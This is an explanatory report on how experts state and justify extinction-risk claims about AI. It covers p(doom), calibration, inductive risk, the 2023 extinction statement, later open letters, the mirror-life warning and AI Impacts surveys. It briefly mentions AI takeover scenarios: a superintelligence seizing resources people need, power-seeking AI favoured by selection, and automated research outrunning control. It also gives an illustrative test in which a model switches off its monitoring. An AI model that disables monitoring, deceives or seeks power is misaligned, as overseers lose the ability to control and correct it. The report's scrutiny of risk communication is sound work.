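# Expert responsibility and calibration in the public debate about AI risk

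## What makes an expert's warning responsible and well calibrated

The public debate about AI risk is about whether artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and how anyone could know. Most participants are specialists, including computer scientists, heads of companies, forecasters and philosophers. Some, such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, tell the public that the danger is real, while others, such as Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, call it remote. The fear mostly concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

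Members of the public can't directly check whether an expert's warning about extinction from AI is correct. Nobody has built a superintelligence, no technology has ever wiped out humankind, and the technical arguments take years of study to judge. Patients also have to trust their surgeons, but surgeons have licences and past operations, while an expert who warns of extinction has no comparable track record. Listeners can still observe how precisely the expert states her claim, what she offers in support of it, and how sure she sounds compared with how much she knows.

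### One number, several meanings

People in the field often reduce a warning to a single number called p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They don't all agree on what counts as comparable. In September 2026, just after researchers at the AI company Anthropic had warned that AI might kill off humanity within a decade, Axios explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list the figures of twelve well-known people, from 0% to 99.9%, but acknowledge that many of the twelve give no time frame and that they don't all mean the same event.

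The figures reported for Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, vary widely. That list puts him at 46%. Al-Sibai's headline, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, came from a podcast on which he guessed there was a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. A headline in The Independent in May 2023 made it 50%. Christiano had published separate estimates for separate events, and was not changing his mind from week to week. He gave 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future, by any route, within those same ten years. The ten years have no calendar date because they start when that AI is built.

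At a single event in 2024, Hinton gave above 50% as his own impression and 10 to 20% after allowing for the opinions of others. Both answers are honest, but a reader who sees only one of them in a table cannot tell whether it takes other people's opinions into account.

### Calibration

When two speakers agree on the event and the date, the quality of their probability estimates depends on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely will happen. Calibration can only be judged over a set of forecasts. If a forecaster gives rain a 10% chance and it rains, 10% may still have been the right estimate.

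The Brier score puts a grade on the whole set. Write each forecast as a number between 0 and 1, take the gap between it and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), square the gap, and average the squares. Zero is perfect and lower is better. Here are two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, on ten invented events:

| Events | Outcome | Anna said | Squared gap, each | Ben said | Squared gap, each |
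|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | happened | 80% | 0.04 | 99% | 0.0001 |
| 5 | did not happen | 80% | 0.64 | 99% | 0.9801 |
| 6 to 9 | did not happen | 20% | 0.04 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| 10 | happened | 20% | 0.64 | 1% | 0.9801 |
| Average of all ten (Brier score) | | | 0.16 | | 0.196 |

Anna and Ben both leaned the right way on eight of the ten events, but Anna scores better because Ben's two misses each carried a penalty of nearly a full point. Anna is also perfectly calibrated on this set, since four of the five events she put at 80% happened, as did one of the five she put at 20%. If Ben's 99% and 1% forecasts had been well calibrated, he would have had about a 0.4% chance of missing two or more out of ten, so even ten events can be enough to reveal overconfidence in someone who is always nearly certain.

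An expert also has to be able to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration alone doesn't show. Someone who said 50% for all ten events would be calibrated, since five of the ten happened, but would score 0.25, worse than both.

### Why one event can't test the forecast

Suppose one expert puts the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next ten years at 1%, and another puts it at 10%. If humanity survives the decade, the first expert will have given that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.90. By the ordinary rules of probability, an observer should then multiply the odds in favor of the first expert by the ratio of the two, which is 1.1. Someone who began at even odds would end at 1.1 to 1, or 52% against 48%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 32 such decades, and that assumes a constant risk for three centuries, which hardly anyone in the debate would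 grant.

If one expert's probability of extinction is ten times another's, extinction would favour the higher forecast by ten to one, but nobody would be left to score it. The forecasts can be scored only if people survive, and then the lowest one always scores best. An expert who said 0% would in that case get a perfect Brier score, whether or not the danger was real.

Climate scientists have faced a milder version of this problem, because they can learn from repeated events, while extinction can happen only once. In the hot, dry American summer of 1988, reporters wanted to know whether the greenhouse effect had arrived. The climatologist Stephen Schneider (1988), in *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, answered that greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces on nature's dice with warm ones. One hot summer can't show that the dice are loaded. That takes more throws,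 and the gases build up in the meantime.

The two experts can forecast nearer things, such as what AI systems will be able to do by a given date or what kinds of accident they will cause. Those forecasts accumulate, and someone can score them. Nobody has the data to settle whether skill at them carries over to forecasting extinction.

Probability estimates can be far off when there are no outcomes to correct them. The blogger titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which 912 college graduates gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 5%. The institute then showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. At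 least one of these answers is badly wrong, and we will never be able to check which.

A modest tone doesn't make a warning well calibrated either. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and, to avoid sounding overconfident, gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his is about 700 times too high. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because geologists have a record of eruptions that justifies the low number, and there is no comparable record for AI. Still, knowing little about a risk is not a reason to put it at 5%, or at any other number.

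### Inductive risk

An old argument in the philosophy of science suggests that experts need not keep quiet until the evidence is in, even when no track record supports their estimates. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) starts from two premises that many empiricists accept, as Richard Jeffrey granted in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956): scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. Scientists therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable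 chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question.

Inductive risk refers to the consequences of being wrong, which affect how much evidence a claim needs before someone asserts it or acts on it. In *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, Heather Douglas (2009) says that hypothesis testing always leaves a gap between the evidence and the theory, and someone has to take responsibility for going beyond the evidence. In *Inductive risk and values in science*, Douglas (2000) uses studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to argue that researchers do this during the research as well as at its end. For example, a pathologist may have to class a borderline slide as tumour or no tumour. An AI tester faces the same kind of decision when judging whether a model's odd answer counts as deception.

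Wrongly judging an AI system harmless could, in the worst case, kill everyone, while wrongly judging it dangerous would delay medicines, reduce incomes and weaken the public's trust in the next warning. Because the first mistake could be so much worse, it is reasonable to require less evidence for taking precautions than for declaring the system safe, and an expert doesn't have to wait for proof before she warns the public.

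High stakes can justify acting on a low probability, but they don't raise the probability. A 2% chance of catastrophe may be enough to justify an expensive precaution. An expert who raises that estimate to 20% because so much is at stake counts the stakes twice, once in the estimate and again when she asks people to act on it.

Critics of Rudner object that scientists can report a probability and let society decide what is high enough. He replied that settling on a probability p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which already involves a value judgement. His reply is too hasty, because an expert can give a range, or say how uncertain the figure is, without treating any of it as settled. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele agrees that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise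 policy makers, because they must put their results in some form that others can use.

P(doom) is a hard case for the objection. Hinton told CNN, according to Axios, that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". If the number is a gut feeling, an expert has little basis for choosing 10% over 5% or 20%, yet the choice has consequences when he announces it on television. He can't leave that choice to society, because he has to make it before society hears the number.

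### Effective or honest

In the same 1988 editorial, Schneider described a "double ethical bind" for scientists who speak on television. Loyalty to scientific method obliges them to give all the caveats, but they also want to make the world better, which requires reaching people, and a twenty-second spot that may reach 50 million people has no room for caveats. All that summer he had watched broadcasters link a single drought, caused by a displaced jet stream, to a century-long trend, and he feared that his field would lose its credibility after one cold, wet summer. He had no formula for balancing the two obligations, but he said that scientists who promote a world view should first admit openly what it is.

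A year later Schneider said much the same to the magazine *Discover*. To get coverage, he said, scientists have to "offer up scary scenarios" and "make little mention of any doubts". He said each must decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added: "I hope that means being both." Critics quoted the passage for years without that last sentence. In 1996 Julian Simon, writing in the newsletter of the American Physical Society, went further and attributed to him advice he had never given, that scientists should consider stretching the truth. Schneider replied there with the full passage and explained that he had been deploring soundbite culture, not recommending exaggeration. The full text supports his account. It is also understandable that the middle of the passage spread, since it plainly describes how to get media coverage and the disavowal is only one sentence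 long.

His solution was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, like the dice, and to back up every soundbite with longer written work that explains the doubts. He didn't think scientists should stay silent. He told Stanford University's news service in 2001 that if scientists refuse to make judgement calls, people who know less of the science will make the decisions.

In his 1996 reply, Schneider also wrote that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while "what to do" is a choice of values. The AI debate needs this distinction. He also wanted scientists who offer a probability to say whether it is objective or subjective and what it rests on. An AI researcher might make three different kinds of statement in one interview. "The model switched off its monitoring in 12 of 100 test runs" reports evidence, and another laboratory can repeat the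 test. "I think there's a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone by 2040" is a personal judgement, and its value depends on the reasoning behind it and on how good the researcher's judgement is. "Governments should halt the training of larger models" advocates a policy, and it depends partly on what people are willing to give up, a question on which a researcher has no more authority than anyone else.

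An expert is entitled to report a test result and also to call for a halt, but it is a problem if people treat the call for a halt as if it had the same authority as the test result. Reassurances have the same problem when people mistake a chief scientist's knowledge of today's models for knowledge of what models will do in 2040.

### Five questions to put to a speaker

The five questions below are a standard written for this report, based on the difficulties above. No published code contains them. They apply to reassurances as much as to warnings.

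1. Is the event defined and dated? Without this the other questions have nothing to work on. "Doom" is not an event until the speaker says who dies or loses control, and by when. "A real possibility" is not a probability either, unless the speaker ties the words to numbers, as the likelihood scales of some professions do.

2. Can others check the basis? In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He got there, as titotal recounts, by giving Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages and multiplying. Trump won. Because Silver had printed his steps, readers could find the likely fault: a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next, so the stages were not independent. A bare "2%" would have taught nobody anything.

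3. Has the speaker a record, or said that there is none? On extinction the honest answer is always "none", and on nearer questions it often is. Christiano told his readers that only one of his numbers had much to do with his day job, and that he wouldn't recommend deferring even to that one. Few speakers on either side volunteer as much.

4. What would change the speaker's mind? Ten more years of survival should barely move anyone, as the ratio of 1.1 to 1 shows. The speaker therefore has to name something closer to hand, say a test result or a kind of accident, that would raise or lower the number, preferably before it happens.

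5. Are interests disclosed? Money is the obvious one: Axios notes that shareholders and investors press the leading AI companies to build fast. It isn't the only one. Safety researchers, as titotal points out, may be motivated to believe that the risk is high, since that makes them people who are saving humanity and not people who fix software. An interest doesn't make a claim false, and someone with shares in an AI company may be perfectly right about its products. It does tell the listener how much to lean on the speaker's word where the second question got no good answer.

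## The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. LeCun did not sign, and neither did the leaders of Meta, where he then worked.

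The idea came from David Krueger, a machine learning researcher. In *Facing AI extinction*, published that April, Krueger (2023) had described the White House press secretary laughing at a question about whether AI might kill everyone, and asked why more experts weren't speaking up. He later told Canadian members of parliament that he had initiated the statement, that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. The organisers first showed the text to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed too.

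### Why it was so short

In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement would help open up discussion. The Center also wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts take these risks seriously. Researchers who worry in private may not know that their colleagues worry too, and a public list of names lets them all find out.

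Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that another reason was to unite people who disagreed about what the danger was and what to do about it. He said a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message".

An earlier letter suggests he was right about what people would sign. In March 2023 another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies. Two months later three chief executives signed the extinction statement, which asked nothing specific of them. The Los Angeles Times (2023) then asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

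### What the 22 words leave out

Unlike "doom", extinction is a clearly defined event. But the statement gives no account of how AI would cause it, and no probability, date or policy. It compares AI with nuclear war in how much priority the risk deserves, not in how large the risk is. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) blurred this distinction by putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The release also credited the coalition with "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems, but signatures show only that the signatories believe it is one.

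Someone could sign the statement in good conscience whether they put the chance of extinction at one in two or one in a thousand, since even a one-in-a-thousand chance of eight billion people dying amounts to eight million expected deaths. The list of signatories therefore doesn't reveal an average estimate, and those estimates have to come from separate surveys of AI researchers. It also doesn't show what share of the field is worried, because the organisers published the names of those who agreed but not the number who declined.

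An obvious objection to the statement is that it alarms people without describing how AI could kill them. It also gives sceptics little to refute. If the signatories had described how extinction could happen, an engineer could have looked for a step that fails. Without that description, a critic can only reply that she doesn't share their priorities.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a broader version of the complaint. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, and they argue that such claims attract political attention before anyone has examined their plausibility. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support. Many of the papers tied the loss of control to machines becoming conscious or self-aware. The criticism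 of those papers is fair, but it applies less to the signatories, because the reviewers searched two databases of academic journals and, as they acknowledge, much of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries.

A week after the statement, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised it, published a newsletter with arguments for concern. It compared the race between AI companies to overfishing, in which everyone loses by acting in their own interest, and argued that natural selection would favour AI systems that preserve themselves and seek power. But the signatories had signed the 22-word statement, not the newsletter, so a reader can't assume that Hinton or Altman accepts either argument.

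### What a signature commits a scientist to

The 2023 page lists names and job titles, without comments. Some signatories have since said more, and they are far apart.

Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians most of what the statement had left out. He said that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and that nobody knows how to control it. Developers can give an AI system goals only approximately, he said, and even a small error might lead a superintelligent system to take the resources that people need to survive. He thought that, without intervention, superintelligence was about five years away. He wanted an international slowdown or pause, and suggested getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, though he said there might be cheaper ways. He still gave no probability, and called the risk only "unacceptable".

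Dawn Song, a computer security specialist, also signed the 2023 statement. Three years later, when she supported a letter about preparing to slow AI down, she described deliberate slowing as "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never become necessary, and asked for rigorous measurement of the risks first. Her views may have changed in between, but someone with her later position could have signed the 2023 statement, and so could someone who wants to dismantle chip factories.

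Signing the 2023 statement therefore commits a scientist only to the claims that extinction from AI is possible enough to be worth preventing and that governments should treat it as they treat pandemics. Those claims were worth making in a field where people were afraid to make them. But signatories have a duty to answer when asked how extinction would happen and how likely it is. Krueger has answered at least the first question. Hundreds of signatories haven't, and other people can't answer for them.

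### The mirror-life warning

In December 2024 a group of biologists published a comparably grave warning in a very different form. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image versions, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. Mirror life would be made entirely of the reversed versions. Nobody can make it yet, but some researchers had begun early work towards it.

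*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science* with 38 authors, explained why scientists should stop trying to create mirror bacteria. An accompanying technical report has 24 authors and runs to 299 pages, according to Myers in *Scientists Call for Halt to Creation of Mirror Bacteria*.

They argue that immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. Experiments support this, since mirror proteins resist the cutting that normally prepares proteins for the immune system to inspect, and don't reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut. The body normally clears them, but mirror bacteria might multiply instead. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and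 many predators might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could still feed, because common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no handedness.

The authors judged it likely that mirror bacteria would evade many immune defences, but wrote only that they "cannot rule out" the worst case, in which the bacteria spread across ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species. They gave no probability either. Michael Kay, one of the authors, explained in a statement quoted by IFLScience that they lacked the information for a definitive estimate.

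They did give a rough date, estimating that nobody could build such an organism for at least a decade. They also asked precisely that nobody try to create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that research on useful mirror molecules continue. Most of the authors had begun as sceptics of the danger, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves one day, so their interests, if anything, weighed against giving the warning. The AI executives also warned about their own work, but they continued it.

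Other scientists can test each part of the argument separately. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to mirror bacteria for microbiologists, suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients. They would have the same problem as mirror bacteria growing on ordinary nutrients, so the experiment shows how well mirror bacteria might feed themselves, without anyone having to make them. Researchers can also check which predators and immune responses depend on handedness. If most of them don't, the warning is much weaker.

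Official bodies responded quickly to the warning. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, a paper about detecting mirror organisms, reports that the British government's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting in January 2025, that further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester, and that Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the recommendations that September. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) applied a framework they had developed earlier for dangerous virus experiments and concluded that the risks of mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

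It is harder to say how complete the agreement is. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that "pretty much everyone agrees", but Glass is one of the 38 authors. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* criticizes much of the discussion for focusing on the dangers, and also describes opportunities.

It would be unfair to demand the same report from the AI signatories. Biologists can predict a good deal about a mirror bacterium because its chemistry would be that of a known bacterium, reversed. Superintelligence is defined by what it could do, and nobody knows how it would work, so the argument about it has no equivalent of the nutrient experiment. The biologists' request was also easier to make, because mirror bacteria offer few benefits that scientists can't get in other ways, whereas AI companies already sell products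 that millions of people use.

Schneider's old advice to back up a short message with longer work that explains the doubts does apply to the 2023 statement. A few of the AI signatories could have written down which routes to extinction they found plausible, where they disagreed, and what evidence would settle the disagreements. The 22-word statement could still have gone out to everyone else.

### The statements of 2025 and 2026

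In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another short statement, which *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reproduces. Unlike the 2023 statement, it proposed a policy: a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, and strong public support. As with mirror life, the burden of proof falls on the people who want to build. But the statement gives no reason to think superintelligence is dangerous, and it doesn't specify who would count as a scientist or how many could dissent before there was no consensus.

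Employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. It contains more argument than the 2023 statement and doesn't mention extinction. It had 1,224 signatories when thezvi reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole field if necessary.

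| Text | Route to harm | Probability | Date | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | none | none | none | make it a global priority |
| Mirror-life article, December 2024 | immune evasion, few predators, wide spread | none | at least a decade until anyone could build it | no attempts to create mirror organisms |
| Superintelligence call, October 2025 | none | none | none | ban until consensus and public support |
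| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | automated research outruns control | none | none, though automation "could be close" | tools for slowing down |

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, went through the 2026 letter clause by clause. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the replacement of humanity, so readers would assume the first while some signatories meant the second. thezvi agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defended it, arguing that a more explicit letter would have had fewer signatories. Soares also claimed that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2 to 20% or above 90%, which leaves out the experts, including LeCun, who put it below 2%.

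Vague wording also makes a text easy to misreport. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly described a request for tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. CNN's headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), presented the same request as a call to slow down now.

The 2026 organisers improved on 2023 in one respect, by letting signatories add comments. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, 70 of 1,134 people had done so. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own endorsement "a bit conflicted" because he distrusts what governments might do with the technology. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a careless attempt to slow AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. Lauren Deason of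 Meta wanted the letter's central phrase to be much clearer. Nate Kratzer, also of Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely, while Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's course "insane and suicidal". Another 267 people on the list signed anonymously, which may have protected their jobs but prevents anyone from asking them what they meant.

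## Surveys that ask AI researchers for the probability of extinction

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about the probability of extinction four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. Their answers give a probability, which a signature on the 2023 statement doesn't. Claims about what AI researchers as a group believe are often based on these surveys.

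### Who answers, and what they are asked

For the 2023 round, the organisers looked up everyone who had published in the previous year at six leading venues for AI research (five conferences and a journal), rather than choosing experts by reputation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18,459 of the email addresses they found worked and that 2,778 people, or 15%, replied. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents could earn $50.

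Each respondent got one of three versions of a question about extinction, assigned at random. In a fourth question, nearly all respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
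|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Outcome is "extremely bad", assuming machines outperform people at everything | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order of size. The mean is their sum divided by their number.

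Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians, but the means are harder to reconcile. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet respondents asked about control gave higher numbers, and chance would rarely produce such a gap in groups this large. Respondents also gave "extremely bad" outcomes an average of only 9% when they had to divide 100% among possible outcomes, even though that category covers more than extinction and the question's assumption about machines should, if anything, raise the figure. Wording alone can evidently move these results by several points.

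AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the figures. The survey went to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. The organisers then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. On the general question, which had no time limit, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, the mean was 18.2%. Of the respondents, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues.

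In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave a probability of 1% or less, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. This conclusion goes a little too far, since about three quarters of them put the chance of a permanent catastrophe at 1% or more, which would be alarming in any other industry.

### One set of answers, three headlines

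Suppose ten invented researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%.

| Summary | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | "Typical AI researcher sees a 5% risk" |
| Mean | 16.4% | "AI researchers put the risk at one in six" |
| Share who say at least 10% | 40% | "Four in ten AI researchers see at least a 10% risk" |

All three headlines are accurate, and the numbers are close to the real ones from 2023. The median is the typical respondent's answer. The mean is the probability a listener should adopt if she would trust one of the ten respondents, picked at random. It depends heavily on the person who said 80%. Without that answer, the mean drops to 9.3%, while the median stays at 5%. The share depends on the threshold the writer chooses. In this sample, 60% of respondents say at least 5%, 40% say at least 10%, and 30% say more than 10%.

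If the two researchers who said 5% had said 10%, the median would have doubled, but the mean would have risen by only one point. Something similar may have happened between the last two rounds, when the median on the general question doubled and the mean rose by about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half say 10% or higher. The doubled median therefore doesn't mean that researchers had become twice as worried.

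### How the results became "half of AI researchers"

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction has some basis. In 2022, the median answer to the question about losing control of AI was 10%, but only 162 people answered it. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question, and the share exceeded half only for the question about losing control. In the 2024 round, the share was 51% across all three versions of the question. That was about 760 people, out of the nearly 20,000 AI Impacts had invited.

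Some of the imprecise reporting began with the survey's organisers. Their abstract has the correct "at least a 10% chance", but a later passage of the paper has "greater than 10%", and the announcement that DailyAI reproduced has "over 10%". In the invented sample, that change in wording would turn 40% into 30%. Pillay (2024) wrote in TIME that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research", but the survey found that 70% wanted it to have more priority than it does now.

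Writers can also pick the statistic that suits them. Grey and Segerie cited the mean estimate for the next 100 years, 14.4%, and called it "extinction risk". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race to superintelligence, cited the 38% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. It did mention that these estimates assumed machines could already outperform humans at every task.

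The most serious omission is "disempowerment", because people could permanently lose control without going extinct. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that it was a small part, and says that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. An accurate summary of the 2024 round would be that half of the researchers who replied saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of power.

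### Objections and replies

Worried researchers may be more likely to reply, which would inflate every figure. An experiment at Harvard shows how large such an effect can get. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put nearly the same question to people who had come to hear Soares argue that superintelligence threatens everyone with extinction. Their median answer was around 50% before he had said a word, and around 70% afterwards. (The question also asked them to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the numbers.)

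Grace gives good reasons to think that the AI Impacts sample was not dominated by people who took part because they feared AI. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so hardly anyone quit when extinction came up. Only about a tenth said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought about that impact little or not at all, and so had no obvious reason to volunteer out of fear, gave the same median probability of extinction as everyone else, 5%.

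The other 85% never replied. A tiny poll of these non-respondents suggested to Grace that perhaps a tenth of them stayed away because of their opinions, though she doubts it was that many. If all of that tenth would have answered 0%, and the rest would have answered like the people who did reply, the median would fall to about the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which Grace says is still 5%. The mean is less robust, because a small group of very worried respondents can raise it by several points.

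Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the question itself, arguing that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. The answer format may also matter, since college graduates surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave far lower figures when they saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5, and that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. Both points are sensible, but all the AI Impacts versions ask for a probability without such examples, so their agreement can't show what researchers would say in the other format. AI Impacts could find out by giving the "1 in X" version to a random part of its next sample.

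Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents also have no special skill at forecasting. In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. In the 2024 round, the two dates were still 56 years apart. Many respondents may not know the arguments about extinction well either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

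Grace defends the surveys on two grounds. The first is that they disprove the earlier claim that nobody who works in AI was worried about extinction. This is convincing, because a survey is a good way to find out whether researchers are worried. The second is that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. This gives the figures some weight but doesn't make them accurate, and Grace herself calls them rough estimates. Superforecasters, who do have a record in forecasting, gave far lower probabilities in a separate tournament, and some critics think that no such number should guide policy at all.

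### A panel that compares notes

AI Impacts' respondents answer alone, whereas *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and can then revise their estimates. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk from AI. The panel estimated that if companies and governments carry on as they do now, 18 of the 24 each have at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years. AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, received the highest estimate, 21.5%.

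These figures may look more frightening than those of AI Impacts because they cover only five years, but they refer to a much smaller event. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. The study therefore can't confirm or contradict the extinction figures.

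IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gave the definition but opened by saying the panel had "found" a "very real risk" of an international catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues more carefully describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. They also warn that small changes to the definitions could push a risk above or below 10%.

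Nobody should read the 24 estimates as separate dangers, because the risks overlap. An AI that helps to build a bioweapon, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent, with 18 at exactly 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be about 89%. The overlap makes the combined chance lower, but we can't calculate how much lower from the individual ratings alone.

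### 241 language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question, word for word, running each model five times at every reasoning setting it offers. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

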